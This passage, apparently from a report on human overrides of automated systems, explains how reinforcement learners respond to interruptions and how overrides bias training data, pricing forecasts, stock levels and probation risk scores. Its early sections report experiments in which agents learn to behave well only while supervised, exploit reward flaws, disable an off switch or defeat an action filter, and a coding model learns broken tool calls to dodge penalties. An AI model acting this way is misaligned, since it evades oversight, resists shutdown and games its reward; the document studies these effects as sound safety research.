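Q-learning values route A at 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 and route B at 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so it keeps A. Empirical Sarsa averages over what happens at the end of route A, which gives 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 5.4. This is less than 6.3, so it switches to B.

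| Method | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9.0 | 6.3 | A |
| Virtual Sarsa, after random tries end | 9.0 | 6.3 | A |
| Empirical Sarsa | 5.4 | 6.3 | B |
| Q-learning, if the software credits rewards to the proposed action | 5.4 | 6.3 | B |

The last row results from a recording error. If the software stores only the proposed action, it credits the rewards of 10 and 2 to that action, whose value settles at 6. Q-learning then treats the operator as part of the environment and also switches to B. The separate log fields for proposed and executed actions therefore matter for training as well as audits.

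While the operator keeps intervening, a system that takes route A receives an average reward of 5.4, which is 0.9 less than it would receive on route B. The lower reward is acceptable if the overrides are temporary, or if the designers want the operator to be free to intervene without teaching the system to avoid A. If the operator will permanently replace half the actions on route A, and the reward measures everything that matters, then route B, which empirical Sarsa learns to take, is the better choice.

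Q-learning can also learn from what the operator does. Suppose the replacement action were worth 12 instead of 2. Q-learning would record the 12, start proposing that action and raise its value for route A to 10.8. It would eventually have found the action through random tries, but the override would let it do so sooner. Keeping the policy exactly as it was requires stopping the updates.

### Search for the highest total reward

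Some methods don't estimate values for individual actions. An evolution strategy, for instance, tries many slightly different policies, measures the total reward each one collects with overrides in force, and moves towards the better ones. Because it compares only these totals, it can't substitute the policy's action for the executed one. In the example, it would compare 5.4 with 6.3 and move towards route B.

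It may also find a third option. The operator might replace the action worth 10 because it looks extreme, but allow a milder one worth 9. A policy that takes route A and proposes the milder action would then earn 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, more than either original option. Empirical Sarsa would miss this option because it chooses the present action by comparing the values of executed actions, 10 and 9, so it would keep proposing the action worth 10.

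Langlois and Everitt describe these as different incentives. A learning method has an "adversarial state incentive" if it favours situations where overrides restrict it less, as empirical Sarsa does by taking route B. It has an "adversarial policy incentive" if it changes its proposals, or the structure of the policy, so that the override doesn't occur. Reward-maximising search has both. A milder proposal may be what the operator hoped for, but the search will just as readily accept one that only looks milder.

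### Tests in small simulated worlds

In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the reward function contained a flaw that the agent could exploit. A supervisor checked the agent's policy in simulation before allowing it to do the real task, and stopped the agent if it exploited the flaw in simulation. Each method behaved the same way in all 100 of its training runs.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa openly exploited the flaw in the reward function, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa learned to stay in the simulation, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by learning to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider the methods that ignored the supervisor arguably preferable despite their low scores, because those methods made the flaw obvious.

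Two further tests show the drawback of ignoring replaced actions. In the first, an agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. In the second, the agent could collect a small reward by drinking whisky, which then replaced most of its moves with random ones. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they take no account of replaced actions, even when the replacements are harmful. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it.

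A designer can handle both the override and the drunken agent correctly by recording them differently. If the software stores the operator's replacement as the executed action, Q-learning ignores the override. If it stores the drunken agent's intended move, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. But someone has to decide how to classify each disturbance, and the software cannot infer that from the rewards.

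*Parenting* (2019) describes a similar world, where a button removes the risk of interruption, and states that an agent rewarded only for speed will learn to press it. Langlois and Everitt's results suggest that whether the agent learns to do so depends on the learning method and on how the software records the interruption. *Parenting* avoids the issue by training the agent on a person's choices between clips of behaviour, on the assumption that nobody would choose a clip of the agent evading human control.

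### Neural networks and language models

The convergence proofs assume a table with a separate entry for every situation and action, so they do not cover neural networks, which share parameters across situations. Learning from an overridden case can therefore alter a network's behaviour in cases that nobody overrode.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested five reinforcement-learning algorithms on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. An automatic safety check, not a person, replaced unsafe actions. Training went better when they also deducted reward each time the check replaced an action. This penalty teaches the policy to avoid being overridden, which makes sense when the safety rule is permanent. Applied to the coat manager's overrides, it would teach the policy to keep avoiding a price after the rival's sale that prompted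 the override had ended.

Policies may also learn to get past the check. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter on its actions.

The findings are least complete for policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that preceded high reward. Developers often use these methods to train language models. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt ran one such method, REINFORCE, in an artificial test that tended to execute the action to which the policy gave the lowest probability. The three actions had rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always proposed the action with reward 1 and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy mostly proposed the worst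 action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its proposals almost evenly between the two better actions and averaged −0.54, so the modification affected its proposals without increasing its reward. Langlois and Everitt did not work out how REINFORCE behaves in general.

*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) applies the Modified-Action model to language models that advise groups. In its example, a group must agree which cards to turn over in a logic puzzle, and may follow the language model's suggestion, reinterpret it or add a card. Advice that would be best if followed exactly may be harmful once the group changes it. Ignoring these changes is a defect in this setting, because the group's reinterpretation is a lasting part of the task.

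### Training on overrides deliberately

Many robotics researchers want the policy to learn from the operator. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an expert gives the correct action for situations the policy has reached, and the policy trains on those answers. In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version, the person decides when to take over, and the policy trains on what the person does while in control.

When a system learns from overrides, an operator who replaces an action also edits the policy indirectly. The screen may offer only a replacement for the current action, but the training software treats it as an example for similar cases later. In the coat shop, a price of 80 euros meant for one week would become a training example for pricing coats. If the manager doesn't know this, the log will contain many replacements that were never meant as training examples. Letting the manager mark an override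 as "this case only" would help.

Researchers disagree about what an intervention should teach. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) points out that HG-DAgger uses the person's actions but ignores when the person chose to step in. A robot trained this way may learn to recover from mistakes without learning to avoid them. The alternative is to penalise the policy for each intervention, whatever the person did next. *ReIL* (2022) combines the approaches by training the policy to perform well, avoid interventions and imitate the supervisor's corrections.

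However, a policy trained only to avoid interventions may leave the task undone. Pronovost and colleagues simulated a lunar lander whose supervisor intervened when it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained this way, using an existing method called RLIF, learned to stay away from the ground. A similarly trained pricing policy might propose last week's price every Monday if the manager never objects.

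Pronovost and colleagues explain the failure by counting the policies that a supervisor would leave alone. If the supervisor intervenes at every departure from the best action, only the best policy escapes intervention. If the supervisor objects to one bad action in one situation, a great many policies escape, most of them useless. Their own method, RIFT, chooses among these policies by also penalising departures from the policy the system started with:

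*reward at each step = −φ(s, a) − ω × D(s)*

Here *φ* is the probability of an intervention, *D* measures how far the new policy departs from the original one in that situation, and *ω* sets how much that departure matters. RIFT taught the lander to land. It consistently beat RLIF, most clearly when interventions conveyed little information and the original policy was already good. It gained almost nothing in a test where the original policy had learned only from interventions, because there was no other knowledge to preserve. All the supervisors were simulated, so these results don't establish how well the method would work with people, who intervene late, inconsistently or for reasons of their own.

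*Q-OIL* (2026) addresses part of that gap by collecting interventions from real people. It models a supervisor with one function for when to step in and another for what to do, and the first depends on how the task has been progressing as well as on the present situation. *MILE* (2025) records the robot's action alongside the person's, but the person decides whether to intervene without seeing what the robot is about to do. Its data therefore reflect a judgement about the situation, whereas the coat manager judges a particular price.

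Training on overridden cases could help the system learn faster. Goecks (2020) found in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* that combining demonstrations with interventions took less data than conventional supervised learning in simulated drone tasks.

Overrides can also happen without a person. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a program decides when to take control from a robot's learning policy and give it to one of two automatic sources of correction. The policy's objective stays the same, but the policy itself keeps changing because it trains on the movements recorded during these interventions.

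### When the training data lack the operator's reason

Forecasting models have a related problem even if they never learn from rewards. They learn what tends to follow the recorded inputs and the executed action. If the operator acted on a fact missing from those inputs, the model may attribute that fact's effects to the action.

Suppose a rival holds a sale in 20 weeks out of 100. In ordinary weeks, the shop would sell 10 coats at 100 euros or 16 at 80. During the rival's sale, it would sell 8 at 100 or 14 at 80. The manager is right to charge 80 in those 20 weeks, because the discount makes a profit of 420 euros and full price makes only 400. The manager leaves the price at 100 in the other 80 weeks.

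The log now shows average sales of 10 coats at 100 euros and 14 at 80. A model retrained on this log without data on the rival forecasts 14 sales at 80 euros in any week, although an ordinary week would bring 16. Statisticians call this confounding. The rival's sale affected both the price and the number of coats sold, but the model treats the whole difference in sales as an effect of the price.

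The error does no harm until something else changes. If the supplier cuts the cost of a coat from 50 euros to 40, the shop's profit in an ordinary week is 600 euros at full price and 640 euros at the discounted price of 80. The retrained model predicts only 560 euros for the discount, so the policy stays at full price and the shop earns 40 euros a week less than it could. As long as the manager discounts only during the rival's sales, checking the forecasts against recent sales figures would not expose the error, because the shop does sell 14 coats whenever it charges 80 euros.

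Overrides can also prevent the event a model is meant to predict. Suppose 100 pumps have identical sensor readings, and the policy proposes to leave them all running. A technician hears grinding in 20 of them and repairs those. Without the repairs, 15 of the 20 would have failed, along with 4 of the other 80, so the risk for pumps left alone is 19%. But only 4 failures among the 100 pumps are logged. A model retrained on this log will estimate a 4% risk for these readings, and the policy will become less likely to propose repairs because the technician's repairs prevented the other 15 failures.

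### Repairing the training data

Engineers can use the log's separate fields to find the 20 overridden pumps, and every other remedy depends on that step. They still can't tell from those fields what would have happened without the repairs. The technician's stated reason may be more valuable, because if "grinding noise" keeps appearing in the log, the company can fit microphones to give the model the information it lacked.

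Engineers might exclude the overridden cases instead. That leaves 4 failures among 80 pumps, or 5%, which is hardly better, because the technician overrode the system on the pumps most likely to fail. Exclusion works if overrides are unrelated to the outcome, for example if the technician picks pumps at random for practice. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes from a reinforcement learner's history is likely to introduce another bias.

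Excluding cases from training can also create a loophole in systems that learn continually. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, trains its Composer model on interactions with users. It originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a software tool. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since those examples never brought a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. This case didn't involve overrides, but the same problem could arise if training left out every case that an operator corrected, because the policy would never be penalized for proposals bad enough to be replaced.

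Weighting is meant to compensate for the missing cases. Each pump without an override also represents similar pumps that had one, so it gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of not being overridden. All 100 pumps have the same readings, so each remaining pump has a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. The estimate is 5 failures per 100 pumps, again 5%. Weighting would help if the sensors picked up some trace of the grinding, because the remaining pumps with readings similar to those of the repaired ones would then count for more. It cannot help with a kind of pump that technicians always repair, because none of those pumps remain in the data.

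A randomised holdout supplies the missing outcomes by carrying out the policy's original proposal in a random share of overridden cases. If the company leaves 2 of the 20 grinding pumps running, it should expect an average of 1.5 failures among those 2. Each of the 2 represents 10 pumps, so the estimate averages the correct value, (4 + 15) / 100 = 19%.

| Cases used for training | Estimated risk if left running |
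|---|---|
| All cases as logged | 4% |
| Overridden cases excluded | 5% |
| Remaining cases weighted by sensor readings | 5% |
| One override in ten withheld at random | 19% on average |

With only two held-out pumps, though, a single estimate could be 4%, 14% or 24%, so the company would need many more cases. It would also have to run pumps that its technician expects to fail, which might be tolerable for a cheap pump with a spare beside it but not for an aircraft engine. A holdout improves learning by sometimes denying the operator control, as Orseau and Armstrong's unreliable button does.

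The coat shop can experiment more cheaply. When the shop buys coats at the original 50 euros each, ignoring the manager's discount during a rival's sale costs it 20 euros a week. That would show how coats sell at full price during the sale, but not how they sell at 80 euros in an ordinary week, which the retrained model gets wrong. To learn that, the shop has to charge 80 euros in some randomly chosen ordinary weeks, each of which costs it another 20 euros.

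A company can also stop overrides from changing the running policy automatically by freezing the version in service, training a candidate separately and having someone compare the two before release. A reviewer who sees the estimated risk for the pumps fall from 19% to 4% soon after the technician began repairing them has good reason to ask why. But if the reviewer checks only accuracy on the recent log, the biased candidate will pass, because its 4% estimate matches the log. The review needs held-out cases or data from before the overrides began, and the reviewer should look closely at how the candidate's proposals have changed in the kinds of case that operators override.

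A team that retrains monthly has time to review overridden cases before training on them. The engineers of the cooling controller BCOOLER retrained it every day, which leaves a reviewer little time to do more than check a summary. At that pace, the rules for selecting training data mostly determine which overridden cases the system learns from.

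## When should an operator correct the prediction instead of the action?

When the coat shop's manager charges 80 euros because of a rival's sale, the override corrects the price but leaves the forecast wrong. The shop could let the manager correct the forecast too. That choice depends on who else uses the forecast, how often the same error recurs, and whether people's changes make forecasts more accurate. Researchers have measured the effect of such changes in supply chains and probation offices, and the results are mixed at best.

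### What a read-only forecast protects

Overriding an action leaves the forecast unchanged for everyone else who uses it. If the manager edits the forecast to get a different price, the stock order and the staff rota may change too, and the people responsible for those may never find out why.

Editing predictions also makes the model harder to evaluate. If managers overwrite the forecasts they distrust, analysts who compare forecasts with sales measure the combined accuracy of the model and the managers, which can stay high while the model gets worse.

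An editable forecast can also hide a decision already made. Suppose the manager wants to sell the coat at 80 euros only to match a poster in the window. If the forecast is read-only, the manager has to override the price, and the log records a departure from the policy. If the forecast is editable, the manager can avoid that record by lowering the full-price forecast from 10 coats to 9. This cuts the expected profit at full price from 500 euros to 450, below the 480 expected from the discount, so the policy proposes the discount. The shop then has no full-price sales to check the forecast of 9 against.

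Syntetos, Kholidasari and Naim (2016), in *The effects of integrating management judgement into OUT levels*, list political pressure among the common reasons for changing forecasts. Managers whose rewards depend on keeping products available typically inflate forecasts to avoid running out. Others inflate them when a product is scarce, to get priority from the supplier. In a small firm, the person who places the orders may then adjust the orders in response to colleagues' usual changes to the forecasts. If the forecasters always add a fifth and the buyer always takes it off, the orders are right, but the forecast is too high for anyone else to use.

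### One price cut, 180 overrides

Letting people correct predictions is most useful when one error affects many decisions. If the rival's price cut affects 30 coats for six weeks, a manager who overrides each price every week enters 180 overrides for the same reason. Giving each override a six-week expiry reduces the number to 30, but the prices then stay fixed even if stock runs low.

Editing forecasts saves work only when the manager can correct something they all share. If the model has an input for the rival's prices, the manager can change it once and the software recomputes the forecasts. Otherwise, a complete edit means changing 90 forecasts a week, because the policy compares three prices for each coat.

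| What the manager changes | Entries over six weeks |
|---|---|
| Every forecast the policy compares, each week | 540 |
| Every coat's price, each week | 180 |
| Every coat's price, once, with a six-week expiry | 30 |
| The shared input for the rival's prices | 1 |

The single entry works only if the model has learned how a rival's prices affect sales. Also, if the rival's sale turns out to cover only hats, that one entry distorts the forecasts for all 30 coats until someone removes it.

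Overriding an action can also leave it inconsistent with related decisions. After the operator changes the coat price to 80 euros to account for the rival's sale, the warehouse still orders stock using the model's forecast, which ignores the sale. The model forecasts that the shop will sell 16 of each coat at that price in the first week, but the shop sells only 14. Across 30 kinds of coat, the warehouse orders 60 too many.

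The manager's reason should therefore determine whether to correct the forecast or only the price. A rival's sale changes what customers will buy, so the correction belongs in the forecast, where it reaches everyone who uses it. If a poster in the window has no effect on demand, the manager should change only the price, because changing the forecast would mislead the warehouse.

### Changing stock levels at an electronics company

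Supply chains are a good place to compare the two kinds of correction, because software first forecasts demand and then decides how much to order, and people intervene at both stages. According to *Enriching demand forecasts with managerial information to improve inventory replenishment decisions* (Rekik, Glock and Syntetos, 2017), changing the order quantities that software suggests is the norm in industry.

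Syntetos, Kholidasari and Naim studied the European spare-parts operation of an electronics manufacturer. Its software set an "order-up-to level" for each part, the level to which new orders should restore the stock. For comparison, managers also had a simpler formula, which multiplied average weekly demand by 19 for the higher-ranked "A" parts (nine weeks for delivery, eight for safety stock and two for the time between orders) and by 23 for "B" parts. Four people could then replace the software's level with their own. The level is a decision computed from a forecast, so replacing it is an action override, although it affects a whole month of orders.

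The database covered about 1,800 parts from April 2009 to May 2011 and contained 4,419 changes. For the 407 parts with enough data, Syntetos and colleagues simulated what would have happened with the managers' levels and with the software's, using two ordering rules. Under the first rule, each order equals the gap between the level and the stock on hand. Under the second, it equals the month's demand plus any change in the level.

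| Parts and ordering rule | Change in value of stock held | Demand met from stock: software's levels | Demand met from stock: managers' levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parts, first rule | −0.61% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| A parts, second rule | −3.16% | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| B parts, first rule | +0.95% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| B parts, second rule | +0.10% | 89.1% | 89.3% |

Syntetos and colleagues conclude that human intervention gives a modest advantage. But they had no data on what a shortage costs, so they had agreed to count a change as an improvement only if stock fell without worse service, or service rose without more stock. Only the 0.61% saving on A parts clearly passes that test. In the rest of the table, the managers' changes either raised both stock and service or lowered both.

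When the managers gave a reason for changing the stock level, it was usually that demand was rising or falling. That is a claim about the forecast, but nobody at the company adjusted forecasts, so the managers changed the stock level instead. They were also often wrong about the trend. A regression on the previous 24 weeks of demand contradicted them in 1,025 of the 4,419 cases, or 23%. If they had edited the forecast instead, the same errors would have affected everything else that depended on it. Syntetos and colleagues acknowledge that some managers may have had better information and recorded "demand increasing" because it was convenient.

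Reductions worked better than increases, and large changes brought the least benefit. The balance of stock and service was best for parts where managers had explained at least three-quarters of their changes. Explaining a change may improve it, as Syntetos and colleagues believe, but managers may also write down reasons more often when they have good ones.

### Changing the forecast

Studies of forecast adjustments also find that lowering a forecast is more likely to improve it than raising it. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that people who raised a forecast more often moved it in the wrong direction. Adjustments increased accuracy on average in three of the companies they studied, and larger changes tended to help more than smaller ones, which often made forecasts less accurate. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets later pooled around 147,000 forecasts from six studies in *Forecast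 value added in demand planning* and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products.

Large changes tended to help forecasts but not stock levels. This may be because people make large changes to a forecast when they know of an event, such as a promotion. A large change to a stock level requires the same knowledge, but the manager must also work out what the event implies for deliveries and safety stock. Syntetos and colleagues also consider the stock decision harder to adjust.

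A more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily raise profit, since it may leave the order unchanged. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment that measured profit directly. A chain of spare-parts shops let its merchants override the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, and profitability rose by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone. This is the best evidence that prediction edits can be worth allowing, but it doesn't establish that they beat action overrides, because the baseline had no human intervention.

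Syntetos and colleagues compared the two stages by setting their results against their own earlier work. Adjusting forecasts had considerable effects on stock and service in the earlier work, while adjusting stock levels had small ones in the later study. A simulation they published in 2011 was consistent with this difference. The earlier field data came from other companies, so differences between the businesses may explain part of the gap. If a forecast edit does have a larger effect than a stock edit, a mistaken one will also do more harm.

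### Overriding risk categories in probation

In the US federal probation system, one record serves as both the prediction and the action. Officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to score each person under supervision on 15 factors. The total, from 0 to 18, puts the person in one of four risk levels, which determines how closely officers supervise them. An officer who thinks the level is wrong can change it with a supervisor's approval.

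In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied 259,571 people assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers had overridden the risk level for 10.6% of them, almost always raising it. The study compared how well the original and changed levels predicted arrests over the next two years, using the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who is arrested again has a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who isn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

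| Type of override | People | AUC, original level | AUC, changed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies, such as severe mental illness | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The steepest fall was for sex-offence overrides, where officers were in effect applying a rule and using little individual judgement. Federal policy allowed them to override the level of anyone convicted of a sex offence, and they put 93% of the people they moved on this ground in the highest level. When nearly everyone is in the same level, the level cannot distinguish those who will be arrested again from those who won't. The much smaller fall for discretionary overrides, from 0.67 to 0.63, is a better measure of how officers' own judgement affected the predictions.

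The officers' stated reasons help explain it. Over half of the reasons for discretionary overrides were factors the tool already measures, such as drug problems and criminal history, so the officers counted them twice. A different kind of reason, given in 8.9% of cases, was that the person's location had to be monitored, which takes more of an officer's time. This is a reason for closer supervision whether or not the person is likely to offend. An officer who raised the level for this reason was not making a prediction, but the study scores the change as one. If the record had listed the risk level and the supervision level separately, the officer could have changed the supervision level without changing the prediction.

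Closer supervision may also have prevented some arrests, just as the technician's repairs prevented pump failures, and this would make a correct override look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because 15.0% of the overridden people were arrested again, whether grouped by original or changed level. But the two figures had to match because they count the same people and the same arrests. The study therefore does not show how much of the lost accuracy came from bad judgement and how much from prevention.

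Most other studies also find that overrides weaken prediction. Cohen and colleagues describe a study by Guay and Parent of 3,646 people in Canada, where officers lowered the risk level in 144 cases and raised it in 93. The AUC also fell in that study, so excessive caution cannot be the whole problem. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant.

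Cohen and colleagues nevertheless advise against banning overrides. Officers who can't change the supervision level might misreport the factors that go into it to get the level they want. A read-only prediction creates the same incentive if officers can change the action only by changing the prediction. Officers need a legitimate way to change the supervision, and the system needs to log changes to the inputs separately.

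### Why people with useful information still edit badly

Knowing something the model doesn't know is different from knowing how far to move its forecast. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, attribute many poor corrections to "naive advice weighting". People average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the two the same weights every time, whether or not they have private information:

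*final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × model's forecast*

Suppose the coat manager uses *w* = 0.5. In an ordinary week, the model correctly forecasts 10 sales at full price. The manager has no private information but guesses 12, and so enters 11, which is worse. In the week of the rival's sale, the manager correctly expects 8, averages that with the model's 10 and enters 9. The manager moves the forecast too far in the ordinary week and not far enough in the week when the private information mattered.

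Correcting a prediction only halfway can spoil the decision. If the manager also averages the forecast for a price of 80 euros, it falls from 16 to 15 when it should fall to 14. The policy then calculates a profit of 450 euros at either price, although the discount would earn 20 euros more.

In an online experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's using constant weights, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, participants could see which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and error fell by 25%. A third experiment steered participants away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, which reduced error by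 34%.

Something like this averaging also appears in the electronics company's data. About two-thirds of the stock levels that managers changed ended up between the software's level and the simpler formula's.

An editing screen can discourage averaging by asking people only how much their private information should change the model's forecast, instead of asking for a whole forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares the two approaches and shows mathematically that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors. Someone who produces a whole forecast has to weigh all the data the model has already used, and does so a little differently each time, which adds errors that asking only for the adjustment avoids. The advantage shrinks if people are erratic in judging the private information, and a perfectly consistent forecaster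 would do equally well either way. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. For the coat manager, the box should be labeled "change in sales because of the rival", and the answer should be −2.

People may still misjudge the size of an effect. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (2015) found that people who were already using the right information consistently tended to underestimate the effect of promotions, so Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong's remedy would not obviously correct that error.

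### Entering a fact and letting the model work out the effect

The operator can enter only the fact and avoid estimating the size of its effect. The manager ticks a box for a rival's sale, and the model calculates how much the sale changes each forecast. Facts are also easier to check than forecasts, since anyone can find out whether the rival held a sale.

But the model must have learned what the fact means. If its training data contained no record of rivals' sales, a new tick box has no effect until engineers retrain the model. They could program in a fixed reduction of two coats as a stopgap, but that is again a human estimate and should be labelled as one.

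Many neural networks have no input that a person could sensibly correct. A network that grades arthritis from a knee X-ray takes in thousands of pixels, and no single one of them means "bone spur". A concept bottleneck model is a network with a correctable stage in the middle. It first predicts a set of concepts with ordinary names, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint, and then computes its answer from those concepts alone:

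*c = g(x)*, then *p = k(c)*

Here *x* is the image, *c* is the list of concept scores and *p* is the final prediction. A radiologist who sees that the supposed bone spur is a shadow can set the bone spur score to zero, and the software computes a new *p*. The functions *g* and *k* stay the same, so the correction applies only to this patient.

A coat model could work this way by reading rivals' advertisements. Suppose it computes a probability *s* that a rival is holding a sale, and forecasts 10 − 2*s* sales at full price and 16 − 2*s* at 80 euros. If it misses the sale and sets *s* to 0.1, the forecasts are 9.8 and 15.8, the expected profits are 490 and 474 euros, and the policy proposes full price. The manager changes *s* to 1. The forecasts are then 8 and 14, the expected profits are 400 and 420 euros, and the policy proposes the discount. If the forecasts for the other 29 coats use the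 same *s*, the software corrects those too.

Such a correction helps if the person judges the concept more accurately than the model does and the answer depends on that concept. But the second stage may be trained on the first stage's scores instead of the true concepts, and those scores can carry other information. A bone-spur score of 0.7 might partly reflect the patient's age, for example. A radiologist who replaces it with 1 then discards information the second stage was using, so the final answer can get worse even though the concept is now right. A correction can also fail when related concepts are wrong. If the network misread a blurred image, it probably got several concepts wrong, and correcting only one gives the second stage a combination that may never have appeared in training. Developers should therefore test corrections on cases with known answers before they give operators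 the control.

### Keeping two forecasts

If no input or concept fits what the operator knows, the software can store the operator's estimate alongside the model's. The shop then has two sales forecasts for the coat at 80 euros, 16 from the model and 14 from the manager. If the shop sells 13, the model was wrong by 3 and the manager by 1. Forecasters call this improvement "forecast value added", the measure Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets applied to their pooled data. The shop can calculate it only if it keeps the model's original forecast.

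One week proves little, but after a few dozen cases the shop can see whether the manager's estimates help, and for which products. If the manager always underestimates the effect of promotions, engineers can correct for that too. But the manager's forecast of 8 sales at full price remains untested unless the shop charges full price in some weeks.

If the shop stores two numbers, it also has to choose which one each decision uses. If the pricing policy uses the manager's 14 and the warehouse uses the model's 16, the shop will again order 60 coats too many. A simple solution is to name one number the official forecast for each case and show both to everyone who relies on that forecast.

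### Asking the model's owners to change it

When an error keeps recurring, the operator can file a change request with the people who maintain the model. The coat manager could ask them to add rivals' prices as an input. The engineers can test the change on past weeks, check its effect on other products, and release it as a new version. Until then, the manager still needs action overrides. A log of 180 overrides, all made for the same reason, would be good evidence for the request.

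In federal probation, a supervisor had to approve every override, and the predictions still got worse. A supervisor sees one person's file and won't know for years whether the decision was right, but a model's owners can test a proposed change against thousands of past cases. Something similar happened with the policy on sex offences. Researchers tested whether a general risk tool worked for people convicted of them, which many had doubted, and found that it predicted their later arrests. They also found that many of these people were arrested less often than others under supervision. The probation system then changed the policy, and officers must now complete a thorough background investigation before they assign a supervision level.

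Reviewers don't have to check every change. Syntetos and colleagues describe Cash Management Solutions, a company that recommends how much cash bank branches and other outlets should order. A branch can reduce the recommended order freely, but the company must approve an increase. This focuses review on increases, which have performed worse than reductions in studies of both forecasts and stock.

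### Which control fits which situation

| What the operator knows | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| A reason to act differently that doesn't affect the forecast | Action override |
| A checkable fact for which the model has an input or a concept | Correct the input or concept |
| A fact with no matching input, but an effect the operator can estimate | Store a separate adjustment beside the model's forecast |
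| An error that recurs in many cases | Action overrides for now, and a change request |

In every row, overriding the action is the better choice when the situation is urgent, because a corrected prediction still has to pass through the policy. An operator who needs a valve closed now can't wait to see what the policy proposes.

Whether operators should be allowed to edit predictions also depends on how soon the results show if their edits were accurate. A shop that lets managers edit next week's sales forecasts will know within a few months whether the edits improve them, and can withdraw the permission if they don't. A probation service has to wait two years for each result. Even then, if the person doesn't reoffend, it can't be sure whether the officer overestimated the risk or supervised the person well. The probation service should therefore keep the prediction read-only and give officers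 a separate field for setting the level of supervision.

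## How often do people override, and do the results improve?

An action override is worth allowing if the operator's action tends to turn out better than the one it replaced. Researchers have studied this in fashion pricing, bail hearings, child protection, stock control, restaurant inspections and parole. Where they could compare people with the system directly, the average override made no clear difference or did harm. But some people, and some kinds of override, clearly did better than the system.

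### The outcome nobody sees

If a shop overrides an AI's price of 100 euros for a coat and charges 80, its sales figures alone can't show whether the override helped, because they don't show how many coats would have sold at 100.

Comparing overridden products with the rest doesn't show whether overrides improve results, because managers choose which products to override. Huelden and colleagues report that at the fashion retailer Zalando, the prices managers set brought in about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit. However, managers can only lower the algorithm's prices, and they often do so when a product is selling worse than expected, so the same products might have earned even less at the algorithm's price.

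Some decisions can't be checked against an outcome. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime in the city, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large US city who received advice from a risk-scoring algorithm. Without a way to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

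The most direct solution is to block a random sample of overrides, as in the pump example. Where that would be unacceptable, researchers can compare people who handled similar cases, if cases reach decision-makers more or less at random. Occasionally a technical fault shows people the wrong output. Researchers can then learn whether people notice mistakes, but not whether they improve on a system that is working properly.

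### How often people override

At Zalando, the algorithm's price takes effect unless a manager changes it, and managers changed about 7% of daily prices. The bail algorithm only makes recommendations, and judges rejected 12% of those to release a defendant and 54% of those to detain one, according to NBER's summary of the bail study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

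Two other systems that only recommend had override rates in between. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores each call for risk. Workers closed 23% of the highest-risk calls without an investigation, although doing so normally required a supervisor's approval. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 parole cases in Georgia near the boundary between two levels of supervision. Officers had overridden the recommended level in 26% of them.

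These rates are hard to compare because only Zalando's system acts by default. The direction of the overrides also varies. The Georgia officers made supervision stricter in 1,254 cases and more lenient in 941, but the bail judges were much more willing to reject advice to detain than advice to release.

The override rate doesn't measure how good the overrides are. In the bail study, the best and worst judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records.

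### Blocking managers' discounts at random

The Zalando experiments are the closest real test of the coat shop arrangement, because managers can override the discount but not the forecast. The optimiser sets a discount for each product in each country, within limits such as a maximum discount and a maximum week-to-week price change.

Category managers propose overrides for the part of the range they look after, such as men's outdoor sportswear. Pricing managers then approve the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country, so individual prices get little review.

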